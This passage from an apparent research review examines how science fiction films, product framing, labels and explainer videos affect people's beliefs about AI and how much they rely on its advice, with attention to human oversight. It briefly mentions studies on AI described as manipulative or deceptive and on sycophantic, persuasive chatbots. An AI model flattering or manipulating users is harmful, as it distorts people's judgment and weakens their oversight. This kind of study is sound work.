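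Comparing people who gave similar answers in March controls for any enthusiasm those answers already showed, but it also removes any effect films had already had on them. Six more months might change little for someone who had watched science fiction for 30 years, even if those 30 years had mattered a great deal. The panel is therefore good evidence against a large, continuing effect, but it is poor evidence on whether beliefs form slowly, as cultivation theory describes.

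The association also varied around this average. Science fiction viewing was associated with a more favourable change in support among people who followed technology news, and a less favourable change among people who often talked about technology. For each step up the four-step viewing scale, the estimated change in support was a gain of about 0.2 points for someone who followed the news nearly every day but rarely talked about technology, and a loss of about 0.25 points for someone with the reverse habits. These combined effects are statistically significant but small, adding less than one percentage point to the share of the differences in autumn support that the model explained.

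*Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* (2026) found that people who used social media or liberal mass media more had more positive opinions of AI, while people with higher science literacy had more negative ones. Adjusting for education or knowledge may therefore be a poor substitute for measuring enthusiasm directly.

Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction. Of the 1,936 respondents, 35 named *Terminator* or Skynet, ten named HAL or *2001*, and five named *Star Trek*. These answers give little reason to think that many people's default picture of AI is a coldly logical machine like HAL, though a film can influence someone who doesn't think of it first.

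### Logic, emotion and realism

People's support for AI reveals little about how they think it works. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, came closer to measuring people's mental models, meaning their working ideas of what a system can do and why. In spring 2020 they asked 1,222 Americans which abilities on a list AI has. About half (624) chose "Think logically and solve problems", while 7% (87) chose "Feel emotion".

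This resembles the hyper-rational depiction, although the list, like the Dublin surveys, had no item about how often AI is right. Nearly half the sample didn't tick logic, which is surprising given the near-maximum ratings for reason in the Dublin survey. But the questions differed, because the Dublin participants had to place AI between feeling and reason and couldn't leave a box empty.

Where people got their information made little difference to their beliefs. Those who named entertainment as a source were somewhat more likely to think that AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were those who named the news. The survey format may explain some of this, because people who tick many sources may also tick many abilities. Nader and colleagues didn't publish a comparison for logic or emotion, the two items most relevant to where the belief in rational machines comes from.

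People's opinions of the portrayals mattered more. Of those who considered entertainment media realistic about AI, 42% said they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI, compared with 15% of those who considered them unrealistic. The first group was also more likely to believe that AI could take over the world (24% against 19% in the published counts), but groups of this size (455 and 175) could easily differ that much by chance.

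Finding a film realistic can shape what viewers believe, but their beliefs can also shape how realistic they find it. Someone who already thinks that people could love an AI will find *Her* realistic. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that seeing a film affects everyone in the same way. Viewers also disagreed about how the films portrayed AI. For *2001*, 44% called the portrayal realistic and 35% called it unrealistic. About a fifth called it positive, about a fifth called it negative, and most of the rest called it mixed.

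People often know that they are borrowing from fiction. Pintér describes a British study by Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger, with 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often brought up science fiction as a joke, a criticism or a convenient comparison, but seldom as a source of facts. Someone who calls a new scheduling program "HAL" may be joking and have no particular belief about its error rate.

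### An experiment with a full-length film

Unlike the surveys, the experiment in *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, randomly assigned people to films. It involved 56 students with an average age of 21. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which a service robot looks after an ageing jewel thief with some dementia, and 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man with a time machine. Only the first film has a robot, but both are science fiction comedies of about the same length, and viewers found them equally absorbing.

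The film happened to suit the study of rational machines, because this robot is one of the few good but unemotional AIs in Rowena Sample's tally. However, the experiment had no version with a warmer robot for comparison.

Straight after the film, and again online about 16 days later, participants answered three sets of questions on five-point scales:

- how clear an idea they had of robots that help elderly people
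- how well such robots fitted their own principles and sense of self
- whether they would use one, for themselves or for a relative

The robot film made people feel clearer about what such robots do. The difference was 1.00 point straight after the film, which is large for a single evening's viewing, and it was still 0.97 points 16 days later.

Whether the change was an improvement is less clear. One question was whether participants could name chores that a robot might do for an elderly person, and one group had just watched a 90-minute film in which a robot did such chores. The scale measured how clear participants felt their idea was, not whether it matched any real robot. A film could give an overseer a vivid but mistaken idea of a system, and the overseer would still score well on a scale like this.

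The robot group's intention to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher straight after the film and 0.12 points higher later, and neither difference was statistically significant. With so few people, the results from straight after the film are compatible with anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect on intentions, based on a mediation analysis with three links. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity was associated with 0.38 points more fit with the self, and each point of fit with 0.79 points more willingness to use a robot. Multiplying the three figures gives an indirect effect of 0.30. As in the Dublin game, random assignment tested only the first link, and an earlier liking for robots could explain the other two. The calculation therefore doesn't show that the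 film made anyone more willing to use a robot. The researchers themselves suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may put some people off it.

The experiment shows that one film can change how people picture a machine, and that the change can last at least two weeks. It measured a self-reported mental model, an attitude and an intention, but no participant used a robot or took advice from one.

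Other experiments have exposed people to less fiction. In one by James Bingaman and colleagues, described by Brewer and colleagues, participants read descriptions of AI paired with pictures. Support for AI was highest among people who read about social progress and saw friendly robots, and lowest among those who read about AI as a danger beyond control and saw menacing characters such as Skynet. This is good evidence that images from fiction can influence opinions, at least for a few minutes and when paired with a matching text.

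An Indian study that Pintér describes shows why the comparison group matters. Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini questioned 128 engineering students who had watched science fiction films and read an article about human–robot interaction. About 77% thought that mechanisation would fundamentally change the world by 2030. The researchers hadn't asked the students what they thought beforehand, so the films may not have influenced their views at all.

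Science fiction may affect beliefs less than other stories do. In memory experiments by David Rapp and colleagues, which Appel and colleagues summarise, people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often when the story had a fantastical setting than when it had an ordinary one. A realistic hospital drama with a diagnostic AI that never errs might therefore influence a doctor more than a film about a spaceship.

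### Robots with bodies and AI that writes

Most of these studies are about robots, but many overseers work with a score, a paragraph or a highlighted area on a scan. Some feelings about robots depend on the robot's body. A robot that lifts patients could drop one, and an almost human face can be eerie in a way that text can't. In the survey by Sundar and colleagues, people who recalled human-like or sympathetic robots had more positive attitudes toward robots, but a credit score has no obvious equivalent of a human-like appearance.

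An effect on attitudes toward care robots might therefore not extend to software, or it could be larger for software. HAL has no body apart from the ship and communicates mainly in words, so a chatbot resembles HAL more than it resembles the robot in *Robot & Frank*.

Questions about "AI" don't fully solve the problem, because many people think of robots when they hear the word. When Nader and colleagues asked for one word to describe AI, 37% of answers were about robots or androids. Respondents also ticked the images of helpful robots (647 ticks) and killer robots (527) most often, compared with 382 ticks for a disembodied voice. When asked directly whether AI has a body, though, 51% said it depends on the context. These answers date from 2020, before ChatGPT, and people who now use chatbots every day may well answer differently.

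Direct experience may matter more than films. Pintér describes a study in which Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues held focus groups, ran an online survey and interviewed people as they met a real robot. Science fiction had raised people's expectations and some fears, but both became more realistic once people met the robot. Overseers may see hundreds of outputs a week, so fiction probably influences them most in their first days on the job. That influence could last longer where failures are rare, or where nobody tells overseers which outputs were wrong, because experience then does little to correct a belief that the system doesn't fail.

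### The missing test of reliance

The main gap in this research is that no one seems to have shown people fiction about AI and then measured how they use AI advice of known accuracy. A brief search found no such experiment, and there are none among the studies of the general public in Pintér's review. Pintér concludes that science fiction gives people shared references for thinking about AI, and that its effects are complex and depend heavily on context. Pintér also found few experiments on how science fiction changes attitudes, and a lack of research on its long-term effects.

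Measuring attitudes toward AI isn't enough to show how a film affects oversight. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, people who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice, but the correlation was only 0.43, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in how much people agreed with the AI. People with more trust also made less use of the underlying evidence (a correlation of −0.29), and one participant who distrusted the system gave that as the reason for checking its claims. A film that made people warier might therefore improve oversight by making them look more closely, or harm it by making them reject good advice, and a questionnaire about trust wouldn't show which had happened.

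The missing experiment on fiction would not be difficult to design. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) compared two groups that received identical advice, labelled as coming from a human in one group and from an AI in the other. Researchers told both groups that the source was 80% accurate. Participants made one judgment before seeing the advice and another afterward, and earned a bonus based on both. To study fiction, researchers could give everyone the same advice with the same AI label and vary the film they watch beforehand.

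Two changes would make this a better test of the hyper-rational depiction. The films should be versions of the same story that differ only in whether the machine turns out to be right, since comparing *2001* with a film without AI couldn't separate the effects of HAL's logic, HAL's mistake and the murders. Some participants should also receive no information about the real system's accuracy. People told that an AI is right 80% of the time have less need to guess from films, so stating the figure could hide an effect that would appear in a workplace where nobody knows the system's accuracy.

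The experiment would need many more people than Appel and colleagues had. Suppose that a film raised trust by half a standard deviation, a fairly large effect for one evening, and that the correlation of 0.43 reflects the effect of trust on reliance. Reliance would then rise by about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group. With fewer than 30 in each, they would most likely find no significant difference even if the film had changed how people used the advice.

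## Telling people what an AI is like before they use it

Overseers may see a film about AI years before they use a real one, but they often read a product page or hear a manager's introduction just before they see the AI's first output. Framing experiments vary how an AI is described while keeping the AI the same, and they are much easier to run than experiments with films. They have fairly easily changed what people think of an AI, but they have seldom tested whether people then make better use of its output.

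### Caring, manipulative or without motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn et al. (2023) asked 310 people to try a chatbot for mental health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group that the AI had no motives, another that it cared about their wellbeing, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Each person then chatted for about 30 minutes. About half of each group (160 people in total) talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest (150 people) talked to ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

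People were much more likely to believe a positive or neutral description of the chatbot than a negative one. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the people told it was caring believed this, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, suggested that the negative description had prompted people to form their own opinion.

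The descriptions still affected the GPT-3 users' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating of the GPT-3 chatbot | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Effective at mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Would recommend to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Generally helpful | 4.96 | 4.24 | 4.50 |

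Trust differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between the group told that the AI was caring and the group told that it was manipulative, which is a large difference for such a brief description. The warning about manipulation mainly lowered trust. Compared with the group told that the AI had no motives, the warning barely changed ratings of the advice, while the caring description raised them by about 0.4 standard deviations. The differences in general helpfulness could easily be due to chance.

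Of the three descriptions, the AI without motives is closest to the hyper-rational depiction, and it did worse than the caring AI on every item in the table. That may be specific to mental health support, where warmth is part of the job, and people might not want a caring AI to score their credit.

The description hardly affected ELIZA's ratings. Average trust was about 1.9 out of 7 in all three groups, and participants largely agreed that ELIZA often made no sense. A favorable description apparently can't make people trust a chatbot that is obviously bad. The ratings were also so close to the bottom of the scale that a warning could hardly have lowered them.

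### How a suspicious user gets a colder reply

Describing a chatbot to people before they use it can change the conversation, because the chatbot's replies depend on what they write. Someone who expects deception may write more coldly. Language models tend to match the user's tone, so the replies become colder too, and the user takes this as confirmation. Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked for this feedback loop using two programs that score how positive or negative each message's wording is.

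Among GPT-3 users who considered the chatbot manipulative, both the user's messages and the AI's became more negative during the conversation. Scores fell by about 0.002 points per message on a scale from −1 to 1, or roughly 0.1 points over 50 messages. Among those who considered it caring, the AI's messages became slightly more positive, though the trend was statistically significant with only one of the two programs used to score the messages. The users' messages showed no upward trend, so the evidence is stronger for a loop that makes conversations more negative than for one that makes them more positive. Among ELIZA users, neither belief was associated with a clear trend.

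Even the evidence for the downward loop has weaknesses. The analysis grouped people by what they believed after the chat, not by what the researchers had told them, so a conversation that went badly may have caused the belief. The published statistics also imply that the analysis treated about 400 user messages as independent, although each person wrote about 25 of them. This makes the trend look more certain than it is.

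If the loop is real, two overseers who question the same AI before accepting its output could get different answers. MIT News also says a flattering description could lead users to follow incorrect advice. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured opinions and the tone of messages, and participants never had to accept or reject an answer known to be right or wrong.

### Toddlers and trained professionals

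Product descriptions more often emphasize competence than kindness. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of such descriptions with a chatbot that helped people plan a trip from Montreal. The chatbot was really one of five customer-support workers, who searched a fixed list of flights and hotels and didn't know which description the participant had read. This kept the quality of service about the same for everyone.

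The researchers introduced the chatbot with one of four metaphors. Other people had already rated these for competence and warmth:

- a trained professional travel assistant (competent and warm)
- a shrewd travel executive (competent but cold)
- a toddler (warm but not competent)
- an inexperienced teenager (neither)

A fifth group received no metaphor. The shrewd executive comes closest to the hyper-rational depiction, although shrewdness suggests self-interest as well as logic.

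Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about how describing an AI beforehand affects people's ratings of it. According to assimilation theory, people interpret an experience to fit their expectations, so promising more should lead to better ratings. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations, so promising less should lead to better ratings.

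In this experiment with 140 people, the results for competence supported contrast theory. Before the chat, people who had read a high-competence metaphor expected more of the chatbot than people who had read a low-competence one (3.10 against 2.41 on a five-point usability scale). After the chat, those who had read the low-competence metaphor rated the chatbot higher (4.02 against 3.58). They were also more willing to keep using it, by a wider margin (4.25 against 3.42).

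The first group was less pleasantly surprised than the others but not quite disappointed, since even their usability ratings went up after the chat. People who had read no metaphor expected almost as much (2.99) as people who had read a flattering one, so the flattering metaphor added little to what people already assumed about chatbots. The unflattering metaphor had more effect because it contradicted that assumption.

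A further experiment compared five metaphors of increasing competence, with about 20 people for each. Willingness to keep using the chatbot was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional. Results for the three metaphors in between (a middle schooler, a young student and a recent graduate) didn't differ reliably from those for the professional. Setting low expectations may therefore make people more willing to keep using a chatbot only if the expectations are almost absurdly low.

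People are also less willing to try an AI that is described as less competent. When Khadpe and colleagues showed 80 other people only the descriptions, willingness to try the chatbot averaged 2.95 out of 5 for the competent metaphors and 1.50 for the others. Sellers therefore have good reason to make a product sound competent, even if users end up liking it less. The descriptions of five real chatbots, including Replika and Woebot, did suggest high competence, with ratings between those of a recent graduate and a trained professional. In a workplace, the manager who responds to such a description may not be the overseer who later has to work with the system, and the overseer usually can't just stop using it.

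The metaphors changed behaviour less than they changed opinions. The researchers used software to sort people's words into categories and found no significant differences in how people wrote to the chatbot. But people wrote more to a supposedly warm chatbot (101 words per conversation against 82) and chatted for about four minutes longer. The researchers didn't plant any errors in the travel information, so the experiment can't show whether people check a "toddler" more carefully than a "professional".

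### Help from an AI that wasn't there

In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested a software placebo in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. They told people that an AI would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, but nothing adjusted the puzzles.

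The first experiment analyzed results from 255 people and used two fake systems. One supposedly read heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam, and the other supposedly responded to the player's mistakes. The mistake-based system raised people's expectations compared with no system, but the more elaborate webcam system didn't do so reliably. People solved about 71% of the puzzles with the mistake-based system, 68% with the webcam system and 71% with no system, and the differences were not statistically significant.

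In the second experiment, each of 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 both times. Afterwards, they still rated their performance as better with the AI, perhaps because nobody had told them how they had done. An overseer who never learns which outputs were wrong is in a similar position.

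These descriptions were all favourable. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, tested whether an unfavourable description would lower expectations. Their 64 participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two it was. The researchers attached electrodes to each person's hand and said an AI would use them to measure stress and adjust the pace of the task. They told about half of them that the system was reliable and had improved performance. They told the rest that it was unreliable and risky, and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed.

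Participants in both groups thought they would do better with the AI. Their estimates, averaged from before and after the task, were 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. How the AI was described made no detectable difference, and Kloft and colleagues concluded that people's expectations of AI hold up even when it is described negatively.

Their own data are less conclusive. On a seven-point question about overall performance, the group with the negative description scored about 0.46 points lower, with an interval from 1 point lower to 0.06 points higher. There could be a substantial effect that 64 people were too few to confirm. Only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI.

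An online follow-up suggests that some people simply hadn't absorbed the bad news. All 90 people in the analysis read the negative description, but 46 of them had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. These 46 expected less of the AI than the other 44 did:

| Expectation after the negative description | Questions optional to get right | Correct answers required | Neutral value |
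|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance with the AI (1–7) | 5.11 | 4.59 | 4 |
| Speed with the AI (0–100) | 70 | 61 | 50 |
| Extra correct answers with the AI (of 200) | 20 | 3 | 0 |

Negative descriptions can therefore lower expectations if people take them in. But even people who had just shown that they understood the description expected the AI to improve their overall performance and speed. When asked to explain their performance forecasts, only four of the 90 said the AI would get in the way. One reason may be that an AI built to make people worse at a task seems too strange to be true. The toddler metaphor is easier to believe because it suggests an AI that is trying to help but isn't very good at it.

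In the laboratory, people also did slightly better when they thought the AI was on. They answered 7 milliseconds faster and got 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. Kloft and colleagues analysed the results with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence until there is enough for one answer. By this analysis, participants who thought the AI was on gathered evidence faster and required slightly more of it before answering.

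People can therefore believe an AI is helping them without becoming careless. However, this imaginary AI never gave an answer. Overseers may be tempted to stop gathering evidence because the AI has already given them an answer, and a placebo experiment can't reproduce that temptation.

### An AI with views on family and religion

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) measured how people used real AI output. They asked 76 Americans and 73 Indians to write two short texts, on topics such as a favourite food or a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. As the participants typed, the language model GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept or ignore.

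Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as how important family, work and religion were to it. The researchers made the chart by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, at least ten times each. They didn't claim to have found the model's true values. Most of the suggestions participants saw were neutral with respect to the values in the chart. A chart like this contradicts the idea of AI as a neutral calculator, which would presumably have no opinion on religion.

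The study measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished text that came from the AI. This share averaged 36% among people who saw no chart and roughly 29% across the three groups that saw one, which is about 20% lower in relative terms. Only one of the three groups differed significantly from the people who saw no chart. That group saw the AI's values before writing and answered the survey about their own values afterwards, and the AI wrote 24% of their text.

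This result is hard to interpret because the people who saw no chart answered the survey about their own values before writing, while the successful group did not. The survey, as well as the lack of a chart, could therefore have affected their writing. The other two groups also answered the survey first, so their comparison with the no-chart group is cleaner, and neither showed a significant drop in reliance. The analysis also treated each person's two texts as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result if people write both texts similarly.

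It is also unclear how the chart worked. People who saw it didn't accept a significantly smaller share of the suggestions. Americans in two of the groups accepted a slightly larger share, but ended up with less AI-written text because they wrote more themselves. The participants may have become suspicious of the AI, or the chart may just have reminded them that the text was supposed to be personal.

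These results don't show whether the participants' reliance became better calibrated, because a question about a favourite food has no correct answer and a suggestion can be bland without being wrong. Texts by people in the successful group resembled each other less than texts by people who saw no chart, which is an improvement if the aim is original writing. Texts in the other two groups resembled each other more.

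### The same diagnosis under two labels

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested the shortest description of an adviser, a label, on the kind of people who might oversee a medical AI. The researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who also read X-rays but have less training in it. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

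The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI. The other doctors also rated it lower, but by a smaller amount that could be due to chance. The label did not significantly change the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites the experiment as a case in which a label changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

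"No detectable change" would be a safer description, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Reliance is also only an inference. The doctors saw the advice before giving a diagnosis of their own, so nobody knows which of them changed their minds.

Both groups were much more accurate when the advice was correct, which mattered far more than how it was labeled. In the two cases with wrong advice, about 28% of the radiologists got both wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, about 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Gaube and colleagues had no group that worked without advice, so some of these errors might have happened anyway. Still, the radiologists' lower opinion of AI doesn't seem to have protected them from wrong advice attributed to it.

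*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) describes a similar experiment, run by many of the same researchers, in which all the advice was correct. This time, 222 doctors rated the advice about equally under both labels, but the radiologists were more confident in their own diagnoses with the AI label, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Doctors were also more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI, by 3% among radiologists and 4% among the others. Neither difference was significant by itself, but the AI label had a significant effect in the combined analysis.

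When an experiment includes no wrong advice, a doctor can do well by agreeing with everything. The apparent benefit of AI labels therefore doesn't show whether doctors became better at telling right advice from wrong or just more willing to accept advice.

People may also rate medical advice lower when they believe AI was involved. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment with 1,050 people in which the same advice was rated less reliable and less empathic, by nearly 0.3 standard deviations, when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. Saying that a human had worked with the AI didn't raise the ratings above those for an AI alone. The experiment measured ratings, and the doctors' results are a reason not to assume that people's behaviour would match them.

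### Opinions, actions and correct answers

The experiments differ in what they measured, and only one of them included advice that was deliberately wrong:

| Description | Effect on ratings or expectations | Effect on behaviour | Right and wrong outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring, manipulative or no motives (Pataranutaporn and colleagues) | Clear with GPT-3, little with ELIZA | Tone varied with what users believed | No |
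| High or low competence (Khadpe and colleagues) | Clear, and reversed after use | None found for competence; longer chats for warmth | No |
| AI help that didn't exist (Kosch and colleagues) | Raised in most comparisons | None found | No outputs to judge |
| The same, with good or bad descriptions (Kloft and colleagues) | Raised under both descriptions | Slightly faster and more accurate | No outputs to judge |
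| The AI's supposed values (Gao and colleagues) | Not measured | Less AI text, significant in one group of three | No |
| AI or human label, some advice wrong (Gaube and colleagues, 2021) | Lower for AI among radiologists | None found | Yes |
| AI or human label, all advice right (Gaube and colleagues, 2023) | None found for advice quality; radiologists more confident in their diagnoses with the AI label | Slightly more accurate with the AI label | Right only |

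Descriptions most often changed ratings, which are also the easiest thing to change. A rating has no consequences for the participant, and someone who has just read that a chatbot is caring can guess what the researchers hope to hear. A wish to please the researchers is a less likely explanation where the ratings went against the description, as they did for the "toddler" after the chat.

Behaviour can also change without a change in ratings. Rahman and colleagues had 240 people rank three shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't. Yet people rated the tailored AI no higher for correctness, trustworthiness or intelligence. However, the study varied the advice itself, not how the AI was described.

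Warnings about chatbots can similarly change people's opinion of an AI without changing its influence on them, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), telling people about an AI's manipulative tactics did reduce how far it shifted their beliefs, although it changed their opinion of the AI more than their stated intention to rely on it.

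The experiment with wrong medical advice is the most relevant to oversight, but its evidence is limited. Each doctor saw only two wrong diagnoses, so there were only about 265 decisions on wrong advice under each label. The label also included nothing about how the AI reasons or how often it errs. None of these experiments tested whether people catch an AI's mistakes after being told that it is purely logical and almost never mistaken.

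## Three videos about language models and their effect on reliance

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how short videos about large language models affect people's beliefs about the models and their reliance on AI answers that are sometimes wrong. One video clearly changed what people believed about the models' mental abilities, but none detectably changed how often people agreed with an AI's answers overall.

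### A machine, a tool and a companion

Each video lasts less than five minutes. In the machine video, the narrator explains that a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Given the start of a sentence about a favourite summer activity, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and picks one of the most likely, such as "beach" or "mountains". The tool video covers uses such as summarising text and practising for interviews, and gives tips on writing clear requests. In the companion video, the narrator compares talking to a model with talking to a close friend and describes the model as empathetic and compassionate.

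The videos draw on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do:

- From the physical stance, a person works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopelessly laborious for predicting a chess move, but it is normally the only way to predict a breakdown.
- From the design stance, a person works from how the machine is supposed to function, for example by following the instructions in its program, and assumes that nothing is broken.
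- From the intentional stance, a person treats the machine as a rational agent with goals and information, and works out its best move.

Dennett argued that people could use whichever stance worked, and that only the intentional stance was practical against the best chess programs of the time. He didn't argue that chess computers really have beliefs.

Chen and colleagues matched the machine video to the physical stance, the tool video to the design stance and the companion video to the intentional stance. The match is loose, partly because next-word prediction is a fact about a program, which Dennett would put under the design stance. More importantly, taking the intentional stance means assuming that the system is rational, while the companion video is mostly about warmth. Dennett's chess player, who expects the best possible move, is closer to the hyper-rational depiction than anyone in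 the videos.

The researchers tried to keep the videos alike, giving all three the same narrator, similar graphics and a section on how models learn from more text than a person could read in thousands of years. But the videos differ in more than one section. The model appears as a robot in the companion video and as a labelled box in the other two. The narrator also ends by calling models "computer programs" in one video, "tools" in another and "social and intelligent beings" in the third. Any effect could therefore come from the drawing as well as the argument.

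### Effects on beliefs and trust

In the first study, in November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The researchers used factor analysis to group the 40 capacities as cognitive, emotional or physiological. They also asked participants how human-like the models are.

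| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on these ratings. Even people who had just heard about empathetic machines rated the emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale, so they kept the common view that AI thinks but hardly feels despite a direct attempt to change it.

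Some of the effect may be people repeating what the narrator told them. To check this, the researchers removed the five capacities that the companion video mentions, and the difference remained. Subtler wording may have less effect. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), a conference poster, reports an experiment with 529 people in which a news story used either human-like or computational metaphors. The choice of metaphor had no effect on the mental capacities people attributed to language models.

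People who had watched the tool video trusted the models' outputs most (4.77 on a seven-point scale). People who had watched the companion video trusted them least (4.31), even though they credited the models with the most mental ability. Seeing more of a mind in an AI evidently doesn't have to mean trusting what it produces, perhaps because friends have opinions and make mistakes. The machine and tool videos also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 and 5.39, compared with 4.70 without a video), although only the tool video included advice on how to do so.

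### Eight questions and an assistant called Theta

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people who rarely or never used language models, and added a test of reliance. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether scuba divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica. Each question came with a paragraph from Theta, a fictitious AI assistant. GPT-4o had written the paragraphs in advance.

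Theta gave the right answer to half the questions. Half of its paragraphs also contradicted themselves, and the researchers varied this separately from whether the answer was right. Every participant saw two paragraphs of each type:

- right and consistent
- right but contradictory, such as one that says diving at Port Royal is possible and then that the government has completely banned it
- wrong but consistent
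- wrong and contradictory, such as one that says diving there is impossible and then calls the site a popular diving destination

The researchers asked GPT-4o for contradictions that a careful reader would catch and a skimmer would miss. They measured reliance as the share of questions on which the participant gave the same answer as Theta.

Agreement barely differed across the four groups. It was 75.8% with no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. With about 1,200 answers in each group, the study could have missed a difference of three or four percentage points, but a large effect is unlikely.

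The companion video again changed beliefs but not reliance, possibly because the two are only weakly linked. In an exploratory analysis, each extra point on the scale for cognitive capacities was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta, while ratings of emotional capacities didn't predict agreement. If the link is causal, a video that raised cognitive ratings by half a point, as the companion video did in the first study, would raise agreement only from 75.8% to about 77%. That change is too small for this study to detect reliably.

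The result is therefore compatible with beliefs having some influence on reliance. A rough estimate from it is that a description would have to raise people's beliefs by nearly two points on the seven-point scale to change their behaviour noticeably, by raising agreement five points. That is a much larger increase than the companion video achieved.

### More suspicion of contradictions

Participants in all groups noticed when Theta contradicted itself. They spent about 77 seconds on questions with a contradictory paragraph and 57 seconds on the others. They were also more likely to want to ask a follow-up question when there was a contradiction (43% against 22%). They agreed with Theta less in these cases, and the drop was largest among people who had watched the machine video.

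| Agreement with Theta | Consistent answers | Contradictory answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | about 84% | about 65% | 75.8% |
| Machine video | 87.3% | 57.1% | 75.1% |
| All four groups | 85.2% | 62.3% | 75.5% |

The two approximate figures follow from the published statistical model. The overall figures are a little higher than simple averages of each row because the model averages the logarithms of the odds. By simple averages, the machine group agreed with Theta about two percentage points less often than the group without a video.

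The machine video seems to have made people more selective, since they agreed slightly more with consistent answers and clearly less with contradictory ones. The effect was statistically significant (p = 0.004 for the comparison with no video), but it comes from one experiment and needs replication.

Dennett's account suggests a possible reason. When an agent that people assume is rational does something surprising, they tend to look for a charitable explanation, such as missing information, before they doubt its rationality. Someone who thinks of a language model as an understanding companion might therefore assume that a contradictory paragraph makes sense somehow, while someone who has just learned that the model picks its words by probability has less reason to be charitable.

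In the first study, only the machine group had to answer four comprehension questions about how language models work. If the second study used the same questions, another possible explanation is that this group read Theta's paragraphs more carefully because they had just taken a test.

### Contradictions and errors

Catching contradictions did not help people answer correctly. They got 45.1% of the questions right when Theta was consistent and 44.9% when it contradicted itself. Guessing at random or always agreeing with Theta would have given them 50%.

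The machine group's extra suspicion could hardly have improved their accuracy, however well they read, because Theta's right answers contained contradictions as often as its wrong ones. Suppose contradictions lead a participant to reject 20 answers, 10 right and 10 wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so the participant would gain 10 correct answers by rejecting the wrong ones and lose 10 by rejecting the right ones, leaving their accuracy unchanged.

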